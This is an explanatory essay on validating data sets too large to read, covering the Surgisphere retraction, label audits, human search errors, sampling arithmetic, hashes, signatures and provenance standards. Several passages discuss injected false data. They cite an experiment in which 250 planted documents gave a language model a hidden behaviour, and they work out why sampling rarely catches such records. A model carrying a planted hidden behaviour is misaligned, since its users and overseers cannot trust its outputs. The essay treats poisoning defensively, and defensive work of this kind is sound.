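# Validating data sets too large for people to check: human judgement, learned classifiers and injected false data

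## What validating a data set means and what common sense contributes

A data set is a collection of records, each of which is a single item such as a document, an image, one person's survey answers or a ship's reported position. Validating a data set means deciding whether it is what its suppliers say it is, and whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. A person can validate forty records by reading them. Reading the records of 96,000 hospital patients, at one minute per patient, would take about forty working weeks, and the text collections behind language models are far larger. When a data set is too large to read in full, people read a sample, look for documents that show where the data came from, or use a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort records into classes such as genuine and false.

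### Origin, agreement and truth

People who call a data set "valid" may be answering any of three questions. The question of provenance is where a record came from and what anyone has done to it since. The question of coherence is whether a record agrees with itself, with other records and with known facts from outside the data set. The question of truth is whether a record matches reality, for example whether a patient's actual weight was the one recorded.

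A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. Take an invented clinic that weighs three patients in March and again in June, and sends the file to a researcher:

| Patient | Height (m) | Weight, March (kg) | Weight, June (kg) | Body-mass index, June | True weight, June (kg), not in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 68 | 67 | 26.2 | 62 |
| B | 1.75 | 81 | 80 | 26.1 | 75 |
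| C | 1.80 | 84 | 85 | 26.2 | 80 |

The provenance is in order. The clinic exists, its staff took the measurements, and the file's hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) matches the one the clinic noted on the day it sent the data. The records are also consistent. Body-mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, matches the recorded weight and height on every row. Nobody's weight jumps between visits, and all the values are ordinary for adults. But the clinic's scale reads five kilograms heavy, so all three patients wrongly appear overweight in June by the usual threshold of 25.

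The same file would be good enough for a researcher who only wanted to know how much each patient's weight changed between March and June, because the five kilograms cancel out. The definition of validation therefore has to include a stated use.

Provenance can also be missing altogether. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student looking for medical data on the sharing site Kaggle, found data sets with no information about their source. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, he and the statistician Adrian Barnett identified 124 published papers with models built on two of them. ThePrint reports that they could not find out who had collected the data, where or when, or whether the patients were real. The records could still be true, but nobody can tell, and that is reason enough to reject them for medical use.

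Wide use of a data set is no substitute for validating it. In July 2026, researchers who had used the stroke data in a preprint defended their choice by calling the data "widely adopted" and citing a figure of more than 100 research articles. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) notes that they had taken the figure from Barnett's work on why the data set is unreliable.

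### False alarms, misses and the rates that measure them

Any check, by a person or a program, flags some records as false and lets the rest through. A false alarm is a genuine record that the check flags, and a miss is a false record that it lets through.

A sensible person could easily have raised a false alarm over official COVID-19 figures. In April 2020 the COVID-19 National Incident Room Surveillance Team (2020), in *COVID-19, Australia*, reported that 1.0% of known cases in Australia had ended in death, compared with 13.5% in the United Kingdom. Someone who knew only the British figure might well have rejected the Australian one as a mistake. It was genuine, and was probably lower because Australia was finding a large share of its mild cases. A reviewer who accepts patient A's 67 kilograms in the clinic's file makes the opposite error, a miss, because that record is false.

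Four numbers measure how well a check performs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 survey responses are false, and a check flags 80 of those and 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

- The base rate is the share of false records before any check: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- The detection rate (also called the true positive rate) is the share of false records that the check flags: 80 in 100, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate (the false positive rate) is the share of genuine records that it wrongly flags: 198 in 9,900, or 2%.
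- Precision is the share of flagged records that really are false: 80 in 278, or about 29%.

Measuring these figures requires a reference set, meaning records whose correct class is already known. People also use reference sets to train classifiers, and getting a good one is often the hard part.

### What a person adds

A person who senses that something is off in a data set is usually comparing a value in the data with knowledge that the data set doesn't contain, such as how heavy people get, how many hospitals a city has, or what a famous actor looks like. Retraction Watch's report on the Kaggle data also covers a collection of images for training stroke-detection models, in which a statistician found photographs of film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Rejecting that record requires no statistical training, but someone has to open the file to see the problem.

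Common sense can expose false data only if the relevant knowledge exists and the reader has it. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned a former student's study of artificial intelligence in a company's research laboratory. The study reported that teams with AI tools produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. According to The Decoder, both it and *Nature* had covered the study. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, two of the university's economists say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". A gain of 44% is large but not absurd, and an ordinary reader had no public count of one company's new materials to compare it with.

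### The Surgisphere database

The best-documented case of common sense applied to a very large data set dates from the spring of 2020. Doctors were giving COVID-19 patients two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, without good evidence that they helped. On 22 May the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), a study of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who received the drugs were more likely to die in hospital. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors and handled the data and the statistics. The World Health Organization soon halted the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, and the British regulator stopped recruitment to another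 trial, run by the Bangkok research unit MORU.

In their paper's passage on validation, Mehra and colleagues wrote that Surgisphere captured all the data from each hospital, checked its completeness against financial records and outside databases, and held certificates under two international standards for its procedures. These certificates cover how a company runs its processes and are not evidence that any particular patient existed.

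The published tables are also arithmetically consistent, which would have reassured a referee who checked the sums. The patients in the four treatment groups and the control group add up to 96,032, and the deaths in those groups add up to the 10,698 given elsewhere in the paper.

The paper had passed peer review. In *Peer review is not a form of quality control* (2020), the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman argued that reviewers for a journal like the *Lancet* care first about whether a paper is important or newsworthy, with quality control "way down on the list". That may be too harsh as a general rule, but in this case the decisive objection came from outside the journal. James Watson, a scientist at MORU, had sent Gelman some statistical doubts about the study, and Gelman posted them on his blog. A commenter then pointed out that the database recorded more deaths in Australia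 than had occurred there, as Watson recalled in the Menzies School of Health Research interview *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*.

*Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial* (Tsirtsakis, 2020) reports that Surgisphere's data had 73 deaths at five Australian hospitals by 21 April. Johns Hopkins University counted 67 in the whole country by that date, and the Australian surveillance team's own report gives 69 up to 19 April. Five hospitals cannot have more deaths than the country they are in, yet 73 is slightly above both national counts. The number of patients was also odd, since the paper originally had 609 from Australia, three quarters of the 810 people with COVID-19 admitted to all Australian hospitals by 19 April.

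Surgisphere said that a hospital in Asia had been listed under Australia by mistake. The *Lancet* printed a correction on 29 May, which The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) describes. The Australian total fell from 609 patients to 63, and the Asian total rose from 7,555 to 8,101. The correction moved 546 patients between continents without changing the overall total. It also removed the objection, because 63 patients can't include 73 deaths and 63 patients in Australia is a possible figure.

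The critics still had to establish where the data came from. The statistics blog StatsChat (2020) identified the Australian data as the easiest to check, because a few telephone calls could cover most of the relevant hospitals in a country with a small outbreak and a concentrated population. Joshua Davis, who headed the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases, contacted the big hospitals. According to Watson, none had heard of Surgisphere or given it any data.

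Other totals looked wrong too. If the African figures were right, hospitals linked to Surgisphere had seen about 25% of the continent's cases and 40% of its deaths, and had recorded them all with detailed electronic monitoring that few hospitals there could provide. An earlier paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, based on the same database, included about 350 patients from three Turkish hospitals by 15 March, but doctors at one of Istanbul's largest referral hospitals told Watson's group that they saw their first patient on 9 March and their second on 16 March.

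The critics did all of this without ever seeing a patient's record. Surgisphere said its agreements with hospitals barred it from even naming them, according to CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows*. Desai's three co-authors commissioned an independent review, but the reviewers withdrew after the company refused to hand over the full data set. The *Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June. In the notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The *New England Journal* retracted its paper the same day.

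Common sense worked well here, but only for checking a total, and it could do that because a trustworthy outside count of the same thing happened to exist. The excess that revealed the problem was four to six deaths out of 10,698. If the five hospitals had shown 60 deaths, the comparison would have found nothing wrong, however bad the other 96,000 records were.

The retraction did not settle the medical question either. A day later, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. RECOVERY's evidence supported one of the retracted paper's conclusions, that the drug brought no benefit, but a correct conclusion does not validate the data it was first drawn from.

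### Accidents and deliberate falsehood

Surgisphere blamed an accident, and accidents do cause many errors in large data sets. These errors occur without regard to the checks. A nurse who mistypes 67 kilograms may enter 670 or 76. A rule that rejects weights above 300 catches 670 and misses 76, and it will catch about the same share of typing errors next month, because the rule does not affect which errors people make. Accidents can also skew thousands of records in one direction. Mehra and colleagues had no code for missing information, so they assumed that a patient whose record did not mention a condition did not have it. A rule like that makes a population look healthier than it is, but it is not designed to evade checks, and a comparison with known rates of illness has a fair chance of exposing it.

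Injected false data are false records that someone adds to a data set on purpose. This is usually called data poisoning when the target is a model trained on the data. Someone who knows about the checks can choose records that pass them, such as a weight of 74 kilograms when the limit is 300, or a number of Australian deaths below the official count. A check's detection rate on typing errors will therefore usually overstate how well it detects injected records.

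It is often impossible to tell whether false data are accidental or deliberate. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, which discusses another study built on Surgisphere's data, notes that fraud is hard to demonstrate because it implies an intention to deceive. One misfiled hospital could explain the Australian deaths but not the figures from Africa or Turkey as well. That is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but without the raw records it does not prove that anyone invented patients. A validator can reject a data set without settling the motive, but possible motives matter when choosing checks, because a check that catches accidental errors well may be of little use against someone with a reason to evade it.

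Validation starts with the checks that rely least on machines and moves towards those that rely on them most. People first read all the data or a sample, then examine the records, hashes and signatures that show where it came from. A classifier replaces the reviewers when there is too much for them to read, and the content itself has to serve as evidence of origin when the records of origin are missing. The next step is to compare the data with each other and with outside facts, the kind of comparison that exposed the Australian total. Each of these checks needs a second look on the assumption that somebody has planted false records to defeat it, and how far to trust the final verdict depends largely on the result.

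## How much people can check by reading everything or by sampling

### Reading every record

Researchers who build programs for sorting scanned documents usually test them on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from the files of American tobacco companies, made public through litigation. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, invoice or résumé. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how a team looked at all 400,000 pages to check the labels. People had to do this because software that searches for mislabelled records misses most of the errors in this collection.

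Nobody had published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach first went through 1,000 pages from each category and wrote criteria based on what they found. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the criteria put cheques under "budget". A different team would write some of these criteria differently, and Larson and Leach accept that their error rate holds only for the ones they wrote.

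Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years reading the pages. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category, with the criteria beside them, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. Any remaining mistakes are therefore more likely to be wrong labels that a volunteer accepted than correct labels that a volunteer rejected, and the true error rate is probably a little higher than the published one.

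The published rate of labelling errors in RVL-CDIP is 10.5%. Of all pages in the collection, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit two or more, which a single label can't express. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the 3,878 pages labelled as letters for which a better label was found, 3,253 were memos. The best published accuracy for a program on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which a program can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

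To find out how far reviewers agreed with each other, the team compared different people's judgements of 1,500 pages and calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judgements on the same page that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if reviewers answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance. The team's kappa was 0.74, which by convention counts as "substantial" agreement.

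If reviewers say "yes" to 90% of pages and "no" to the rest, two people answering at random at those rates would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A kappa of 0.74 then means that the reviewers agree on 0.82 + 0.74 × 0.18 = 95% of pages. They disagree on about one page in twenty, which is high for a fault that affects only one page in ten.

Some of this disagreement comes from the question reviewers are asked. Deciding whether a page contains a US Social Security number leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether it is a letter or a memo. A separate review looked for such personal data in RVL-CDIP and related collections. Its kappa was 0.918, measured on two smaller collections from the same archive.

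Disagreement can also change the data set itself. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, describe how other researchers tried to rebuild ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. The new version differed from the original, largely because of how its builders combined several people's judgements. Changing how many people had to agree on a label produced very different data sets.

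A collection of 260 million documents is not unusually large for training a language model. Such a collection is 650 times as large as RVL-CDIP, so the same seven volunteers would need about 1,300 years to read it, and finishing in two years would take 4,550 people. These estimates may be too high, since student volunteers presumably don't work full time. But even full-time readers who spent one minute on each document would need about 2,170 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Larson and Leach say that for most benchmarks nobody can routinely repeat a review like theirs, and they recommend checking the records while a collection is being built, when it takes far less effort.

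The RVL-CDIP reviewers also had a fairly easy question, because a reader can usually tell from the page whether a document is a memo. Checking whether the memo is genuine may require facts that aren't on the page, and looking those up takes longer than a minute. Doctors checking Surgisphere's data, for example, telephoned Australian hospitals.

### Why reviewers miss rare records

Even if somebody paid for the 2,170 person-years, the readers would miss some of the false records, and they would probably miss a larger share if false records were rare.

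Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people search pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When a single series mixed common, rarer and very rare targets, people missed 11%, 25% and 52% respectively. The mixed series is the closest to data validation, because a real data set is likely to contain many typing errors and perhaps a few invented records.

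Wolfe and colleagues thought that people give up each search sooner after a long run of images without a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often did see the tool but pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They ran a similar experiment with 20 observers and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. Observers without this key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Observers with the key missed 4% and 10%. They had made nearly as many mistakes at first (27% for the rare tools), but corrected most of them.

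A button for going back is easy to add to a review, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Wolfe's group still found the effect in harder searches of luggage X-rays, after trying to rule out hasty answers. It also occurs in specialists. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers when the images came up in ordinary clinical practice, but 12% when the same images appeared in a set where cancer was common. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, as Fleck and Mitroff point out, so hasty key presses are not a plausible explanation for this difference.

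Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a searcher can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the searcher wants before answering "present". Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion about 1.8 standard deviations towards "absent".

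It is unclear how far this applies to people reading records. Caruso and colleagues found in the same data that the shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Searchers who get such feedback keep learning that there was nothing to find. People who review data rarely get it, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate what happens to them. The smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals published striking results more readily. And when people sort items one at a time without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they start to include milder cases in the rare category. A data reviewer who has seen nothing suspicious for a week might therefore begin flagging harmless records.

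Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that people were more likely to miss targets when they were rare, even without feedback. Their 60 participants each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers took this into account, knowing how rare the target was did little more to help them predict accuracy.

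That paper's title overstates the evidence. Dewis and colleagues randomly assigned people to rare or common targets, but they couldn't randomly assign daydreaming, and they conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Tedium is still a plausible cause of misses. The task lasted only 1,420 searches, and a person reading one document a minute would read that many in three working days.

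People appear to miss very rare targets much more often than targets that appear one time in a hundred. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than radiologists, so the 27% doesn't predict how professionals would perform, but the drop from 92% is very large.

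None of these experiments asked people to find false documents. Readers may do better than searchers glancing at a picture if they know what a false record would look like, and much worse if they don't. The best policy is probably for a review manager to slip known false records into the pile and count how many the reviewers flag, which gives a detection rate for those records. Airport X-ray machines similarly project images of weapons into the pictures of real bags.

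Planting known targets may also reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower answers and searching in pairs, and that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people miss rare targets because of their criterion for reporting one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, describes experiments with known targets scattered through the task, again with feedback. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit was greatest for targets of the kind they had practised on, so reviewers trained on clumsy forgeries may be no better at finding careful ones.

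Whether it helps to have a second person read each record depends on why the first person missed something. If each reader independently misses 30% of false records, both will miss only 9%. *Errors in visual search* reports experiments suggesting that misses are close to random when a target is plainly visible, so a second look should catch many of them. Targets that are hard to see are more often missed repeatedly. Similarly, a second careful reader may well miss a convincing false record for the same reason the first did.

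### What a random sample can find

People can learn whether 5% of 260 million documents are faulty by reading a random sample, provided that every document has the same chance of being chosen. The first thousand documents in a file are not a random sample, because files are often sorted by date or source.

Let a data set have N records, of which k are false, and let a reviewer read n of them chosen at random. Each false record has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out. The chance that all k of them stay out is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself k times, which for a small sampling fraction is close to exp(−nk/N). The chance of meeting at least one false record is therefore

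1 − exp(−nk/N), approximately.

This reaches 95% when nk/N is about 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05.

If 5% of records are faulty (k/N = 0.05), a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. Estimating the error rate requires a larger sample. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 faulty records, and the estimate would fall between roughly 3% and 7% in 19 samples out of 20. Checking 400 records at a minute each takes less than seven hours. A sample of this size gives almost the same precision for a data set of 260 million records as for one of a million.

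The same arithmetic gives a useful rule for samples in which the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Statisticians call it the rule of three: if n random records contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. (If the rate were higher than that, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.) For a collection of 260 million documents, a clean sample leaves room for this many faulty ones:

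| Random documents read, no fault found | Fault rate is below about | Faulty documents that could remain | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.6 million | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 260,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26,000 | 500 hours |
| 3.1 million | 0.0001% | 250 | 26 person-years |

The last row is included because 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden behaviour in one well-known data-poisoning experiment. In a collection of 260 million, that is about one document in a million. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would include about three of the planted ones on average.

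The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every faulty document they read. If their detection rate is d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − exp(−dnk/N), and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/d. At a detection rate of 70%, the required sample grows from 3.1 million documents to about 4.5 million. At the 27% that Mitroff and Biggs found for the rarest items in their game, it grows to 11.5 million, or 96 person-years. The rule of three likewise puts an upper limit of 3/(nd) on the fault rate. If reviewers can't recognise a type of false record at all, a clean sample puts no limit on how common it is.

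False alarms are also a problem at this scale. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, observers without the correction key wrongly reported a rare tool in only 0.06% of the displays that had none. Even with a rate this low, reviewers would flag about 1,900 genuine documents out of 3.1 million, along with at most a few of the planted ones. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged document, and fewer than one in 500 would be planted.

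Checking a sample by hand takes little work and reliably finds common faults, but it is nearly useless for finding very rare ones. Most accidental errors that matter for ordinary statistics are common, since an error that affects one record in a million will rarely change an average. But someone who injects false data can plant too few records for a sample to find, yet still enough to have the intended effect.

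### How a sample compares with a full count

RVL-CDIP is unusual because an error rate estimated from a sample can be compared with the result of a full review. A research group first checked 1,000 pages in each of the 16 categories of the training set, the 320,000 pages that developers use to build their programs rather than test them. Leaving out pages with several valid labels, the group estimated an error rate of 8.1%. The same group later reviewed all the training pages and found a rate of 8.97%.

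That is a good result for most purposes, and it took a twentieth of the reading. But the sample looked better than the whole collection, and chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The two figures are 0.9 percentage points apart, while the sampling error for 16,000 pages is only about 0.4 points at 95% confidence.

Larson and Leach suggest that people who go through a whole category see more of the pages near its boundaries, and so judge them differently. They add that some errors only become noticeable across many pages. Press releases turn up under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers only realised they were more common under "presentation" after reading a great many of both. The group may also have become better at spotting errors in the intervening years, which Larson and Leach mention as a limitation. They conclude only that a sample *can* understate the error rate,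 and one comparison on one collection doesn't support much more than that.

Sampling is bad at finding faults that only show when records are compared, and a bigger sample doesn't help much. Suppose a supplier of customer reviews copies one review and changes the name, so that two "customers" tell the same story about a broken kettle. Each review looks fine on its own. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing each review, and so only about one chance in 10,000 of containing both. Even then, the two reviews may go to different checkers. Programs that compare all the records with each other are much better than people at finding copies.

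### The case for reading a little

Despite these limits, reading a few hundred records out of millions can be worthwhile. The best argument for doing so is an audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, *Quality at a Glance* (2022). It covered 205 collections of text, each in one language or pair of languages, from five large public data sets that developers use to train translation and language software. Programs had gathered the text from the web and sorted it by language. Volunteers read samples, typically of about 100 lines, and judged whether each line was usable and in the right language.

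At least 15 of the 205 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst problems were in languages with little text online. Volunteers could see many of these faults without being fluent in the language.

A random sample of 100 lines is enough to reject a collection if none of them is usable. By the rule of three, we can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the lines in the whole collection are usable. The developers who had already trained software on such collections could have done this check in an hour or two.

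Paullada and colleagues make a similar observation about machine learning data sets in general, which are usually too large to examine thoroughly. Researchers have found many of the problems through cleverly designed tests, but they found some of the most disturbing material by going through the data by hand. A test detects only the kinds of fault its designer thought to look for, whereas someone reading a hundred records may notice one that nobody had imagined, such as a photograph of Rambo in a set of stroke patients.

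### Choosing which records to read

A simple random sample comes mostly from the largest parts of a data set. If one hospital supplied 0.1% of the records, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one record from it on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. In stratified sampling, the reviewer avoids this by dividing the records into groups, or strata, for example by supplier, language or year, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

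The earlier RVL-CDIP estimate came from a stratified sample of 1,000 pages per category. A simple random sample of 400 pages would have given a fair idea of the overall error rate, but it would have contained only about 25 letters and 25 résumés. That is too few to show with any precision that labels are about twenty times as likely to be wrong for letters as for résumés.

A reviewer who samples small groups more heavily has to correct for this when working out the overall fault rate. Suppose a data set has 9.9 million records from supplier A, of which 2% are faulty, and 100,000 from supplier B, of which 60% are. A reviewer reads 200 from each and finds 4 faulty records from A and 120 from B. Pooling the two samples gives 124 out of 400, or 31%, which is about 12 times the true rate. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the records gives the correct figure, 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% =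 2.6%. The reviewer has also learned that most of B's records are faulty. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about four records from B, so the reviewer could easily have missed the problem.

Stratifying, or sampling each group of documents separately, saves reading only when there is some reason to suspect one group more than another, such as an unknown supplier or a site that appeared last month. Suppose the 250 planted documents all come from one website that contributed 10,000 documents. They make up 2.5% of that site, so a sample of 120 of its documents has a 95% chance of including at least one. Without a reason to suspect that site, though, reviewers would have to sample every site. If the whole collection comes from sites of that size, there are 26,000 of them, and reading 120 documents from each adds up to 3.1 million again. Grouping by site does help after a discovery,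 because one planted document is a good reason to read the rest of that site.

Grouping can also speed up the reading itself. Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, built Inspector, a tool for checking texts that a program has made by altering existing ones. Developers make such texts to get more training data, but the alterations sometimes ruin them. For example, deleting words at random turned "ends up being surprisingly dull", a negative comment on a film, into "up being surprising", which is still labelled "negative". Inspector lets a reviewer select a few texts, see which alterations they share, look at other texts with the same alteration, and accept the whole group at once. It also displays scores for grammar and fluency, and a language model's assessment of each label.

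Fifteen people, mostly doctoral students in computer science, tried Inspector and a plain version without these aids, for up to 20 minutes each. One task used film reviews and the other posts that might contain hate speech. On average, participants identified 277 correctly labelled film texts with Inspector and 82 without it. For the posts, the figures were 259 and 63. Participants rated grouping by alteration as the most useful feature, but didn't find it helpful to group texts by linguistic features, such as whether the original contained a negation.

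Grouping by origin probably worked better because a program that deletes words at random damages many texts in the same way, so a reviewer who has seen a dozen has a fair idea of the rest. Two sentences that both contain "not" may have nothing else in common. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from grouping, because participants also had the scores and the language model's opinions. Kang and colleagues concluded that no single aid removed the need for people to inspect the texts.

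Accepting a group after reading a few of its members means judging it from a small sample. In one of Kang and colleagues' illustrations, a user has inspected 14 texts with the same alteration and marked 11 as good. With so few texts inspected, the share of bad ones in the group could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. Someone who accepts the whole group on that evidence is accepting a lot of bad texts, and should at least sort the group by one of the scores and read those with the lowest scores, as Kang and colleagues suggest.

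Inspector could group texts reliably because it had made the alterations itself and recorded each one. A reviewer of someone else's data has to rely on the sources given in the file. If 250 planted documents carry the name of a respected newspaper, grouping by source will put them among that newspaper's genuine articles, and a reviewer who has read a few dozen good ones is likely to accept the whole group.

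## Checking origin from records, hashes and signatures

A newspaper's name on a document is only a statement by whoever supplied the document, and a forger can type it as easily as an editor can. Checking it means following the document back to the newspaper. A validator can do this for a whole data set in five steps:

1. Ask who collected each part of the data, when, how and for what purpose.
2. List everything anyone has done to the data since, such as translating, cropping or merging it with other data.
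3. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with the hash that the supplier recorded.
4. Verify the digital signatures on the files or on the list of hashes.
5. Mark every record that can't be traced.

Why a data set was collected matters because people record what they need. A hospital's billing file may be reliable about operations but leave out illnesses that nobody charges for. Marking the records whose origin can't be traced lets an analyst run the analysis with and without them and see whether the answer changes.

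*Data Provenance*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, lists hashes, signatures, certificates and a document's metadata (stored details such as its author and date) among the things to check. It also notes that tracking usually begins when an organisation first receives the data, so any earlier history has to come from the supplier. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives the most detailed instructions. It recommends that the original data be signed, that each revision be signed by the person who made it, and that all changes be kept in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite.

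### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change is obvious. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as a given one.

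A single hash for a whole data set shows that something has changed but not where. Separate hashes for 260 million documents would show which ones had changed and take up only about 8 gigabytes.

A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one originally hashed, but not who computed that hash. Anyone who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash posted next to it, so the hash should come through a different channel or carry a signature.

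### What a signature proves

A signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the recipient would still get 4 from the signature, and the check would fail.

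Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody can factor in practice. A large quantum computer could factor them, so NSA and its partners recommend newer kinds of signature.

The recipient also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate authority, which checks identities, signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, say, a particular newspaper, but the recipient then has to trust the authority.

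A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, and that the signer had the private key. It doesn't prove that the signer was authorized to use the key or that the contents are true. If the clinic with the faulty scale had signed its file, the signature would be valid and every weight would still be five kilograms too high.

### Signed manifests for data sets

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes VAMP, a Microsoft design from 2021 that applies these tools to machine learning data. The creator of a data set hashes the data and any labels, lists the hashes in a small file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. Labels need protection too, because somebody could change a page's label from "memo" to "letter" without changing the page itself. The manifest can be stored inside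 the data file, next to it or on a server.

Before training a model, the developer verifies the manifest's signature and recomputes the hashes. When a developer makes a new data set from old ones, its manifest points to the manifests of the old ones, and a trained model's manifest can point to its training data in the same way. Someone with a finished model can then follow the pointers back to the original sources. A public ledger keeps each manifest or its hash and records the order in which the manifests appeared.

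Stokes and colleagues contrast VAMP's signature checks with statistical methods for detecting poisoned data, which produce misses and false alarms. The comparison is fair for tampering after the creator signs. The paper's title refers to preventing poisoning, but VAMP can do nothing about false records already in the data at signing. If a collection contains 250 planted documents when its creator signs it, they will pass every later check. A creator who leaves a source out of the manifest can also produce a valid signature.

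### Credentials for photographs and video

The main standard for checking the origin of media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A file's credential is a signed manifest, which contains statements about the file's history, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file (C2PA, 2025). An edited picture's manifest can refer to the earlier picture and its credential. A timestamp from an outside authority shows that the file existed by a certain date and keeps the credential valid after the signer's certificate expires.

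Software that reads a C2PA credential checks that it is properly formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. These checks do not establish whether the statements in the credential are true.

According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, joining C2PA's interim list took little more than emailing in a certificate, but in 2026 only products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can make signatures that count as trusted. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under it while their certificates were valid still pass under the older rules, so a validator should note which list a signature relies on.

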